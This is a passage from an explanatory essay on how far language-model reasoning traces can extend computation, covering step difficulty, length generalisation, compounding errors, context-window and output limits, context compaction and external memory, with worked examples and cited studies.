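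One token per item is an optimistic assumption. At the rate Gemini 2.5 Pro used tokens on the majority task, a trace for 100,000 bits would need 8 to 9 million tokens, more than 30 times what fits in a 256,000-token context window. It would take about a day to generate. An ordinary program can count the same bits in a fraction of a second.

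## Can a single step of a trace still be too hard for one pass?

Sikka and Sikka are right that a single pass still produces each token of a trace. The Turing-machine simulation divides any algorithm into steps that one pass can manage, but a trained model may write a trace with larger steps. Whether a step is too hard therefore depends on what one pass must compute to produce the next correct token in the trace the model actually writes.

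### One multiplication, three traces

The product of 48,213 and 7,906 is 381,171,978. A model can write this result at once, or it can first write a line for each digit of the second number, as children learn to do at school:

- 48,213 × 6 = 289,278
- 48,213 × 900 = 43,391,700
- 48,213 × 7,000 = 337,491,000

It can also write out how it gets each line. For the top line, 3 × 6 is 18, so the last digit is 8 and the carry is 1. Then 1 × 6 + 1 is 7, and so on to the left.

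| Trace | What the model writes | Hardest task for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Only the result | Find the first digit of the product |
| Medium | Three lines and their sum | Find the first digit of a line or of the sum |
| Fine | Every digit multiplication and every carry | Multiply two digits and add a carry |

The first digit is hard because it can depend on all the others. For example, 33,333 × 3 is 99,999, but 33,334 × 3 is 100,002, so changing the last digit of a factor can change the first digit of the product. A model that writes from left to right must write this digit before it has worked out anything else. Each step in the fine trace combines two digits with a carry of at most 8, so it has only 900 possible cases, however long the numbers are.

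Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that multiplying whole numbers is in TC0, so the theorems do not rule out even the coarse trace, although models rarely learn to multiply in one pass. Models also sometimes write traces with steps that are too large for them, as GPT-5.2 did when it skipped to a wrong total on the majority task.

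A trace with smaller steps makes the arithmetic easier but adds searching. Long multiplication of two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications, and for each one the model has to find the right two digits and the latest carry in a text that keeps growing.

### Why a trace may not work at greater lengths

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, study whether a model can learn to do this searching on texts longer than any it was trained on (length generalisation). Their idealised learner receives every correct trace up to some length and selects a simple, limited-precision transformer that fits them all.

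Earlier research linked this learner to C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers do. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, compare counts and look at tokens a fixed distance back. If a C-RASP program solves a task, the idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on that task. In experiments, real transformers also tend to generalise on tasks that have such a program and fail on tasks that don't.

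Kraus and colleagues prove that if a yes-or-no problem has a trace that a C-RASP program can write with a fixed, finite set of tokens, the problem is in TC0, however long the trace is. Under this learning model, a trace therefore doesn't let the transformer solve problems outside TC0, although with suitable weights it can.

In the proof, Alice has the input and Bob has to write the trace. The program uses the input only through a fixed number of counts and a few recent tokens, so Alice can send Bob everything he needs in a short message. For a million-token input, each count takes about 20 bits. Alice's message determines Bob's final answer, however long his trace is. The number of possible messages is polynomial in the length of the input, so a circuit can store the answer for each one in a table. TC0 circuits can also compute the counts.

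If TC0 and NC1 differ, the cups problem is outside TC0, so the idealised learner cannot generalise on it to arbitrary lengths. But the theorem does not give the length at which the learner fails. It allows test inputs far longer than the training inputs, so a model that learned from lists of 30 shuffles might still handle 60. The theorem also doesn't contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, which lets precision grow with the length of the text and doesn't consider how a model would learn the weights.

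### Copying and finding the latest value

One of the two operations that cause the trouble is copying text that contains repetitions. To copy a string such as 0110110, a model has to track its place in the string, but the last few tokens may occur in several places, so they don't always identify that place. A model that relies on numerical positions instead has to match positions that did not appear in training.

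The other operation is finding the latest value of something that changes repeatedly. If a program sets x to 2, then 5, then 2, then 7, all four assignments match the query "x", but only the last gives its current value. The Turing-machine simulation needs both operations, first to locate the head and then to read its cell.

Kraus and colleagues solve the copying problem with signpost tokens, which are unique labels for the items in the input. The trace repeats the label of the item it is working on, so the model can search for a matching label instead of working out a position. To move to the next item, the model writes the next label.

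For the latest value, they record each change together with the old value. Suppose x starts at 2 and the trace records the changes 2→5, 5→2 and 2→7. The model can then find the current value by counting:

| Value | Starting value? | Changes into it | Changes out of it | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The current value is always the only one with a balance of 1. The count does not depend on the order of the records, so attention never has to pick out the most recent one.

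With these two changes, the learner can generalise to traces of any length for any Turing machine. The trace uses four tokens for each step of the machine: the machine's state, the label of the current cell, a separator, and either a change or the word "keep". The trace's length is proportional to the sum of the machine's running time and the input's length.

The proof needs an unlimited supply of labels. Numbers written in ordinary digits don't meet this requirement, because there are only ten digits. But a real model has a finite context window, and Kraus and colleagues point out that it needs only half as many labels as the window has positions. A window of 256,000 tokens would need 128,000 labels, about the size of some models' whole vocabulary. They also concede that it can be tricky to decide which changes to record in a real-world problem that doesn't resemble a Turing machine.

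### Testing the labels

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with six layers and 25 million parameters on problems of up to 30 items, then tested them on up to 60. For parity, models using the ordinary trace, which gave the running result after every bit, failed on inputs longer than those in training. The new trace recorded only the starting value and each change, so for 0010100 it was "even, odd, even", one token more than the number of ones. Models using this trace worked reliably at twice the training length.

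Labels also clearly helped models evaluate Boolean formulas. On a task in which five objects repeatedly swap places, models with labels generalised to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes helped further. In a simpler version with two kinds of object, Kraus and colleagues looked at the first mistake in each failed trace. Labels greatly reduced copying mistakes, but in long traces models still often updated the objects' places wrongly unless they also recorded changes.

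These results come from the best three of seven training runs, which Kraus and colleagues chose partly by accuracy on longer problems. When the training problems had up to 50 swaps, only one run generalised on the swapping task. The researchers suspect that these models needed more training.

They also tested three open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ordinary numbers as labels and five worked examples in each prompt. Labels generally improved accuracy on formulas and swaps, with larger gains on longer problems. In another test, the models read a list of variable assignments and had to give the final values without a trace. All three did much better when comments in the code recorded each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". But the comments also repeat the new value, which may account for part of the gain. None of the three is a reasoning model, so it is unclear how much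 labels would help the systems that write the longest traces.

### Tasks for which generalisation is provable

Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the training method that developers use, can succeed on particular tasks. Their transformer has one layer and no positional encoding. It reads clauses such as "b = g(a)", where g is some action, and writes the value of each variable in turn.

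How far the model generalises depends on how many actions lead from one state to another. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, a model that has learned from short problems can solve much longer ones. On a clock with six positions, for example, only a move of three leads from 2 to 5. If several actions connect the same two states, attention spreads to irrelevant clauses, and the model generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length. For example, when the trace follows only one of five cups, 24 different shuffles move that cup from place 2 to place 5.

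By this definition, a trace that records the whole arrangement of the cups belongs to the favourable case, because for any two arrangements, exactly one shuffle turns the first into the second. So a trace can be easier to continue when each step records more information.

Huang and colleagues prove that repeated self-training helps in the unfavourable case. In each round, the model writes traces for problems of some length, learns from them, and can then solve problems twice as long. Ten rounds would extend a model from 5 steps to 5,120, if the setting allows problems of that length. In their experiments with shuffles of five objects, several rounds brought the model's accuracy close to that of the favourable case.

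This does not contradict Kraus and colleagues' theorem, because each clause has its own variable name. As they point out, the names have to come from a growing set and so work much like signposts.

### How much fits in one step

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how large a step today's models can manage, which theorems about growth cannot determine. They used a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of their numbers. The prompt contains all the knowledge and the whole plan, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

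Without a trace, none of the models tested could add more than six numbers with at least 80% accuracy, including DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about one trillion. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so this limit, too, comes from what the models have learned. When the words stood for two-by-two matrices, no model could multiply even two of them without a trace, a task that takes eight multiplications and four additions.

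With a trace, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, Grok 4 could add 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. These models are now out of date, but the gap shows how much a model can gain by dividing a task into steps it can do.

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how well models solve mathematics problems without a reasoning trace. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that would take a typical AIME participant three and a half minutes, and that this time had doubled roughly every nine months. The estimate is rough, because Claude judged how long people would need. If the trend is real, a step that is too hard for one model to do in a single pass may be manageable for its successor.

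### The compounding of small errors

Even if every step is easy, a long trace gives a model many chances to make a mistake. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this as a general argument against autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the text so far. He assumed that each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem. The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong") reproduces his posts. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making this argument in September 2025.

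Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects a mistake, a share s of runs is still free of errors after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For half of the runs, s is 0.5:

| Accuracy per step | Steps that half of runs survive | Steps that 90% of runs survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
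| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,053 |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of ten lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy does this but looks minor on a test of single steps, which is why Sinha and colleagues call diminishing returns an illusion. By the same formula, GPT-5's result of 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions.

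The algebra is right, but it assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that none can be undone. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) treats it as an open question whether these assumptions hold for trained systems that use a verifier, or whether a model with recoverable errors fits such systems better.

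A model can be far more reliable over a long trace if it can correct its mistakes. Suppose a right running result has a 1% chance of becoming wrong at each step, and a wrong one has a 10% chance of becoming right again. After 1,000 steps, the result is right about 91% of the time. If mistakes were permanent, it would be right only 0.004% of the time.

A commenter in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the same objection. A model can write a wrong answer in its trace and later correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. Counting only the errors that the model never corrects would defend LeCun's formula, but e would then have no reason to be constant, and the exponential decline depends on a constant e. For example, if the chance of a fatal error at step k were 1/(k + 1)², half of all runs would never fail, however long they lasted.

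### Models that follow their own mistakes

Errors can also make further errors more likely, and the formula then overestimates how well models do. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked only for the new total, without a trace. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, about half of the runs would have lasted 69 turns without a mistake.

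Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors don't explain the drop on their own.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share of wrong answers. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones did worse than at the start. But as the share of wrong answers grew, accuracy at turn 100 fell for every model, including those with more than 200 billion parameters. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow many mistakes with more.

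Qwen3 models that wrote a trace before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task instead of imitating the text. Another possible reason is that the software removes old traces from the history, and the new traces did not refer to earlier answers. Removing older turns also helped models without traces, but works only if the recent turns contain everything the model needs.

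Asking models to check their earlier work was less successful. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among many short answers helped much less than writing a trace.

Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated records of failed agents on three more realistic tests. They judged that a pattern similar to self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). In one shopping task, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it could no longer succeed. These percentages are rough because it is often a matter of opinion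 whether a step in such a task was a mistake.

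## How much computation fits in a context window and an output cap?

The theorems allow a trace to grow with the problem, but every product stops it at a fixed number of tokens, so even a model that makes no mistakes will run out of tokens if the problem is large enough. The output cap is the maximum number of tokens a model may generate in one response, and it limits how many sequential steps the model can take. The context window limits how much text the model can work from at any one time. A task can exceed either limit while staying far below the other.

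### The limits in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and Anthropic's *Models overview* list almost the same limits for the two companies' leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon can write much longer responses.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Output cap (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 |
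| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default, 1,048,576 at most |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,048,576 | 65,536 |

The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash come from *Official gemini-3.8-flash Spec Sheet Published* (2026), in which the reseller APIYI reports Google's specification. Argon's default cap comes from AI Toolbox (2026), a maker of browser extensions for chatbots. Its maximum comes from 杨's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (2026; roughly, "Google's Gemini 4 Argon goes live with an output limit of one million tokens"). 杨 adds that the prompt, the trace and the answer share one window. A response can therefore approach a million tokens only if the prompt is short.

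Google's previous output cap was 64,000 tokens (Kumari 2026, *From coding to cyber defence*). Kumari also gives a cap of 300,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic's own table lists 128,000. The larger figure may refer to batch jobs, which run in the background, because Anthropic allowed up to 300,000 tokens in such jobs for several earlier models. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, has a context window of only 200,000 tokens and an output cap of 32,000, so an argument that relies on a particular budget can go out of date within about a year.

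Most traces end long before they reach the cap, because the user or the developer also chooses an effort setting. GPT-6 Astra has five, from "low" to "max", and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the same five for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic sets the default to "high" for Fable 5.2 and "medium" for Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash has three settings. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes Google's setting as a control on the maximum depth of the model's thinking. None of these settings specifies a number of tokens. If a model at "low" effort stops after 500 tokens and fails, we can't tell from that failure whether 128,000 would have been enough.

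### Steps in one response

In a model with 80 layers, a response of 128,000 tokens can reach a serial depth of about ten million layers. The reasoning trace and the final answer both count towards the output cap, even if the developer hides the trace from the user.

Long responses take time and money. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Opus 5's speed as 52.8 tokens per second. At that speed, a response of 128,000 tokens takes 40 minutes, and one of a million tokens takes more than five hours. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, 128,000 tokens cost $6.40.

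The cap applies to each response separately, so the harness can prompt the model to continue in another. OpenAI limits Astra's input to 922,000 tokens, which leaves just enough room in the window for one full response. After a prompt of 26,000 tokens, the model could fill the window with eight full responses, or 1,024,000 tokens. This works only if the earlier traces stay in the window. Some software deletes them between responses, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists an option to preserve them. Once the window is full, the harness has to remove or summarise older text before the model can continue.

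### The Towers of Hanoi

For some tasks, the answer is too long to write. The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked on one peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, the player has to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If n − 1 disks take T moves, n disks take 2T + 1. One disk takes one move, so two take three, three take seven, and n take 2ⁿ − 1.

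The number of tokens per move depends on the format. The move [3, 0, 2], in which disk 3 goes from peg 0 to peg 2, has nine characters. Google's *Understand and count tokens* uses a rule of thumb of four characters per token, which would make this about two or three tokens. Five to ten is a more cautious estimate, because tokenizers often use more tokens per character for digits and punctuation than for words. The table gives the smallest number of disks for which the list of moves exceeds each limit.

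| Tokens per move | Limit of 64,000 | Limit of 128,000 | Limit of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 disks | 17 disks | 20 disks |
| 5 | 14 disks | 15 disks | 18 disks |
| 10 | 13 disks | 14 disks | 17 disks |

Raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to a million adds only four disks, because each extra disk doubles the list. If the model works out every move in its trace and then repeats the list as its answer, it can handle about one disk fewer. For ten disks, the list has 1,023 moves and takes about 10,000 tokens even at ten tokens per move, so none of these limits can explain a failure at ten disks. This matters in the dispute over a 2025 study in which Apple researchers gave this puzzle to reasoning models.

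The individual moves are easy. One can even find a move without working through the earlier ones, because the number of zeros at the end of its number in binary tells which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so it moves the third-smallest disk. Only the length of the list grows exponentially, and a short program can print the whole list:

```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
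    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(n, start, goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

The program is the same for three disks and for 30. For 30 disks, it prints more than a billion moves. At ten tokens per move, a model would need about 10.7 billion tokens to write them out, or more than 80,000 responses of 128,000 tokens each. A compiled version of the program could write them to a file in minutes. But the program also has to generate every move, and for 64 disks, a computer generating a billion moves per second would need 585 years.

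Whether the program counts as a solution depends on which skill the question is meant to test. Writing a correct program shows that a model can describe the procedure, while writing out all 8,191 moves for 13 disks correctly also requires it to carry out a long procedure without a mistake.

### Two megabytes of memory

Solving the puzzle takes very little memory, even though the list of moves is enormous. With 20 disks, each on one of three pegs, there are about 3.5 billion possible arrangements, so the current one can be recorded in 32 bits, which fit in two tokens of 17 bits each.

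A window of a million such tokens can hold 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. ApX, a website that collects model specifications, lists a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens for Google's Gemma 4. With that vocabulary, each token would carry 18 bits and the total would be 2.25 megabytes. The columns inside the model contain far more numbers than this, but the model computes all of them from the tokens, so two runs with the same text in the window have the same columns and the same probabilities for the next token. Two megabytes is a maximum, and a trace in readable English holds much less information because most sequences of tokens are gibberish.

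Other tasks need more memory than the window has. The dynamic-programming method for the traveling salesperson problem with 20 cities stores up to 20 million route lengths, which would fill 20 windows of a million tokens at one token per length. Trying every route requires storing only the current route and the best one so far, but there are about 10¹⁷ routes. So a system with little memory may still be able to solve a problem, but only by a method that takes far too many steps.

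### A window is as powerful as the same amount of memory

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, studied transformers with a fixed number of parameters, fixed precision and a context window of s(n) tokens, where n is the length of the input and s(n) is at least n. The transformers can write a trace of any length but can read only its latest s(n) tokens. Li and Wang proved that the transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n).

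One half of the proof shows that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer. The machine keeps the latest s(n) tokens on its tape and computes the next token in a scratch area whose size is proportional to s(n). It then adds the new token, drops the oldest and wipes the scratch area. Because it reuses the same space for every token, the space it needs doesn't grow with the length of the trace.

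The other half shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. Li and Wang's transformer does this by repeatedly copying the oldest symbols in the window to the end of the trace, changing only what the machine's step changes, so the window always holds a complete and current tape. The window works like a queue, in which items enter at one end and leave at the other. The simulation that writes one token per step won't work here, because the machine may return to a cell that it last changed a million steps ago, and the token recording that change has left the window.

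Rewriting the tape takes about s(n) tokens for every step of the machine. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), Li and Wang reduced this to about s(n)ᶜ, where c can be as close to zero as one likes if the transformer has enough heads and layers. For a machine that runs for a million steps on a tape of 1,000 cells, the three methods compare as follows, with constant factors left out:

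| Method | Window (tokens) | Trace (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Write one token per step and keep everything | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rewrite the tape at every step | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Li and Wang's faster method, with c = 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |

These proofs show that suitable transformers exist, but no chatbot is known to manage its window this way. The proofs also show that a small window doesn't necessarily prevent a long computation, such as testing every assignment of a SAT formula in turn.

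### Every real computer is a finite-state machine

In Li and Wang's theorem, the window can grow with the problem. In a product its size is fixed, so critics can correctly call the model only a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of possible states. Each possible content of the window is one state. With a million tokens of 17 bits each, the number of states has about 5.1 million digits. If the software always picks the most probable token and drops the oldest text when the window is full, the current content determines everything that follows, so a run that never stops must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat from there forever.

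No finite-state machine can check whether brackets match at every depth of nesting, because it would have to count without limit. The same limit applies to every physical computer, because its memory is finite. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, for example, has about 2 to the power of 128 billion states. Laptops can still check brackets in practice, because a 20-bit counter is enough for a million levels of nesting, and both a laptop and a context window have room for much larger counters.

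The argument matters in practice when a task needs more memory than the system has, as with the 20 million route lengths. It is also a fair objection to calling a chatbot Turing complete, meaning able to run any algorithm, because that requires memory without a fixed limit, which a model with a fixed window doesn't have on its own. *Position* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*.

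### How much of the window a model can use

The advertised window is the amount of text that the software accepts. A model usually becomes less accurate well before it reaches that limit.

One explanation is the way attention divides weight among tokens. Softmax gives each token a weight proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points more than every other token. It receives 69% of the weight among 10,000 tokens but only about 2% among a million, because the small weights of the irrelevant tokens add up. A model can compensate by making its scores more extreme, but it has to learn to do so.

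In February 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues published NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares almost no words with the sentence needed to answer it. For example, a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden, where the opera house stands. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised window. At that length, most of the models tested scored less than half of what they scored on short texts.

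Longer inputs can reduce a model's performance even when it finds the right passage. In October 2025 Yufeng Du and colleagues added irrelevant text to mathematics, coding and question-answering problems. As the input grew, the performance of the five models they tested fell by between 13.9% and 85%, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. It also fell when the added text was only blank space, and when the researchers masked the added tokens so that attention ignored them. Masked tokens receive no attention weight, so dilution of attention cannot be the whole explanation. The models may also have been trained on too few problems that start so far into a text.

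Developers now publish results for much longer texts. One common test, MRCR v2, hides several almost identical requests in a long conversation, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject. The model must then reproduce the reply to a particular one. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% on average for conversations of up to 128,000 tokens, but 26% at a million. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% at 256,000 tokens and 76% at a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, about four months older, had scored 18.5% at a million.

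Newer models have replaced all of these, and the usable part of a window can grow quickly, as it did from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But these are the developers' own results on a retrieval test, and tasks that combine information from many parts of the text may become unreliable at shorter lengths. Finding the latest value of a variable in a long trace is similar to MRCR.

Filling the window is also expensive. When a prompt to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the price of the input and charges one and a half times as much for the output. A request with 922,000 tokens of new input and a full response costs about $28. In a long task, each request has to include the accumulated text again, although OpenAI charges only a tenth of the input price for text it has stored from an earlier request. Developers therefore have reason to remove old text long before the window is full, both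 to keep the model accurate and to save money.

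## Can summaries and external memory make up for a finite window?

A harness can shorten old text or move it into files, so a task can continue long after the context window fills. This works well when the remaining steps need only a small part of what came before, but the harness may remove something the model later needs.

### How compaction works

Compaction replaces older parts of the text with a shorter summary. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) follow the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asks it to fix an error in a file:

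1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and the user's request. The model asks to read the file, and the harness adds the contents to the text.
2. The model finds the mistake on line 42 and writes a correction, which the harness applies.
3. The model asks for a test run. The output is so long that the text passes a threshold, which Codex sets below the size of the window.
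4. The harness sends the model the whole text with a fixed request for a summary.
5. The summary replaces the history, and the model continues from there.

If the summary leaves out the test results, the model has to run the tests again, or it may wrongly treat the job as finished. If the correction is missing, it may search for the same mistake again.

Most agents start compaction when the window is 90% to 95% full (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). But according to *Slipstream* (2026), agents often start much earlier because models become less accurate as the window fills. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode can shorten or remove old tool results before resorting to a summary.

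The harness often keeps the full history on disk, but the model no longer reads it. Summarising it from scratch for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Each new summary therefore builds on the last, and a fact that one summary omits stays lost unless the model finds it again.

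### How long a summary has to be

For the five cups, a perfect summary is the current arrangement, written in five digits. Even after a million shuffles, it contains everything the later steps need, so the harness can delete the record of the shuffles.

But no later shuffle can correct a mistake in those five digits. Suppose the arrangement is 31452, but the summary records 31542. The next two shuffles in the earlier example, 42315 and 23451, then lead to 45123 instead of 45213. Two cups are in each other's places, even though the model applied both shuffles correctly. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect such an error from the summary alone.

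Other tasks don't allow such a short summary. Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a message from Alice, who has the full history, to Bob, who must answer a later question using only the message. They prove that the shortest summary that allows a given accuracy is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob answer with that accuracy. Mathematicians have worked out this minimum length for many kinds of question. The minimums apply to every model, because no amount of computation can recover information that the message lacks.

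For example, suppose an agent has listed the N software packages that a program uses, out of U possible packages. The user may later ask whether any of them appear on a list of packages with security flaws. That list could name any package, so the summary has to identify the whole set, which takes at least N·log₂(U/N) bits. For 1,000 packages out of a million, this is about 10,000 bits. A summary can hold that much, but a general description of the packages would not identify the set.

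Tirmazi and colleagues tested Anthropic's compaction service on a similar task. They gave it 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and told it that every later question would ask whether a particular address was on the list. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote summaries of about 1,750 characters that described the list in general terms. It then got 50.5% to 55.5% of the answers wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list in the window, it got 2% wrong.

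A Bloom filter, a table of bits that records approximately which items belong to a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size. A 15-kilobyte filter would reduce this to 1%, according to the formula for its error rate. The summaries therefore did much worse than is theoretically necessary. The test covers only one service and an unusually demanding kind of question, but it shows why exact values should be stored in a file. The full list is about 900 kilobytes, and an ordinary program can search it without error.

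### Erasing finished work

In some tasks, a model can learn to mark the text it no longer needs. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write three special markers. The first opens a subproblem, the second separates the working from the answer, and the third closes it. When the closing marker appears, the software deletes the working and the markers and keeps the answer. Subproblems can be nested.

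With a SAT formula, for example, the model can open a subproblem to test whether a variable can be true. If it finds a contradiction, the software keeps only that conclusion, and the model can try false with almost as much free space as it had at the start.

Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed size can use this kind of erasing to simulate any Turing machine. To simulate a machine that runs for T steps and uses S cells of tape, the transformer writes a number of tokens proportional to T and needs a window proportional to S.

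The proof depends on the model waiting to summarise the tape until the text is about twice as long as a new summary would be. By then it has written about S tokens of new work since the last summary, so spending another S tokens on a summary only doubles the total. Summarising after every step would add about S tokens per step. A machine that runs for a million steps on 1,000 cells therefore takes about two million tokens to simulate, but the window never has to hold more than about 3,000.

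With a window of polynomial size, such a model can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains all of NP, including SAT. The limits on running time remain, because the model still has to write a token for every step.

Yang and colleagues tested small transformers with windows of 2,048 tokens. For SAT formulas with ten variables, erasing reduced the longest text from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. Accuracy was 100% with erasing and 50%, no better than guessing, without it. For Einstein's puzzle, in which clues about five houses determine who owns the fish, erasing reduced the longest text from 151,192 tokens to 3,335 and raised accuracy from 25% to 97%.

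The comparison puts ordinary traces at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues cut off any text that exceeded the window. It measures how much space erasing saves, but is weak evidence of whether erasing improves the reasoning. The models also learned from traces that a conventional algorithm had produced, with every marker in the right place. But when an agent works on a large program for a user, no algorithm can determine which details will matter later.

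### Memory outside the window

External memory keeps the details and postpones the choice of which ones to put in the window. Suppose an agent discovers that a new version of a library breaks a program's login page. It writes a note, and the harness indexes the note by file name, keyword or a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the agent works with the library again a week later, it searches the index, and the harness copies the best matches into the window.

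Each of these steps can fail. The model may not write the note, or may not search for it later. A search for "upgrade" may miss a note that says "new version", or return an outdated note. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that tested memory after earlier facts had reversed. In that experiment, memories that only added notes did worse than no memory, while withdrawing the contradicted notes preserved accuracy.

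In theory, external memory removes the limit of a fixed window. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-U-PaLM to a dictionary of unlimited size that stores values by name. On each cycle, a harness fetches the current prompt from the dictionary, inserts the stored values that the prompt refers to, and sends the result to the model. It then searches the model's output for new values and stores them, and one of these values determines the next prompt.

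The prompts simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. The prompt for state A, for example, instructs the model to leave the current symbol unchanged and move right, then switch to state B if the symbol was 0 or stay in state A if it was 1. The machine has only 15 states and two symbols, so there are at most 30 different prompts. If the model always answers these correctly, the simulation is exact, however long the computation runs.

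The harness stores the tape, tracks the head's position, even if that number has thousands of digits, and copies the right symbol into the prompt. Schuurmans restricts the harness to very simple text operations so that it could not run every program by itself. But the model's part is just as simple, and a table with 30 rows could replace it. The result proves that a fixed window is no barrier in principle, but it is not evidence that a model can plan a long computation or organise its own notes.

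*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) describes the dependence on external text processing as a weakness of this result. It argues that ordinary token-by-token generation is universal without a separate memory, but the generated text has to serve as the unlimited memory.

### Treating a long input as data

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep even the user's prompt outside the window in *Recursive Language Models*. The harness stores the prompt as a variable in a Python program and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code that searches the text, divides it into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. The results stay in variables, and the model sees only a short extract of what the code prints. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the output cap.

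Suppose the prompt contains 5,000 customer questions and the task is to list every pair of customers who asked about the same topic. The code can call a model to label the questions one at a time, then compare the labels of all 12.5 million pairs without calling a model again.

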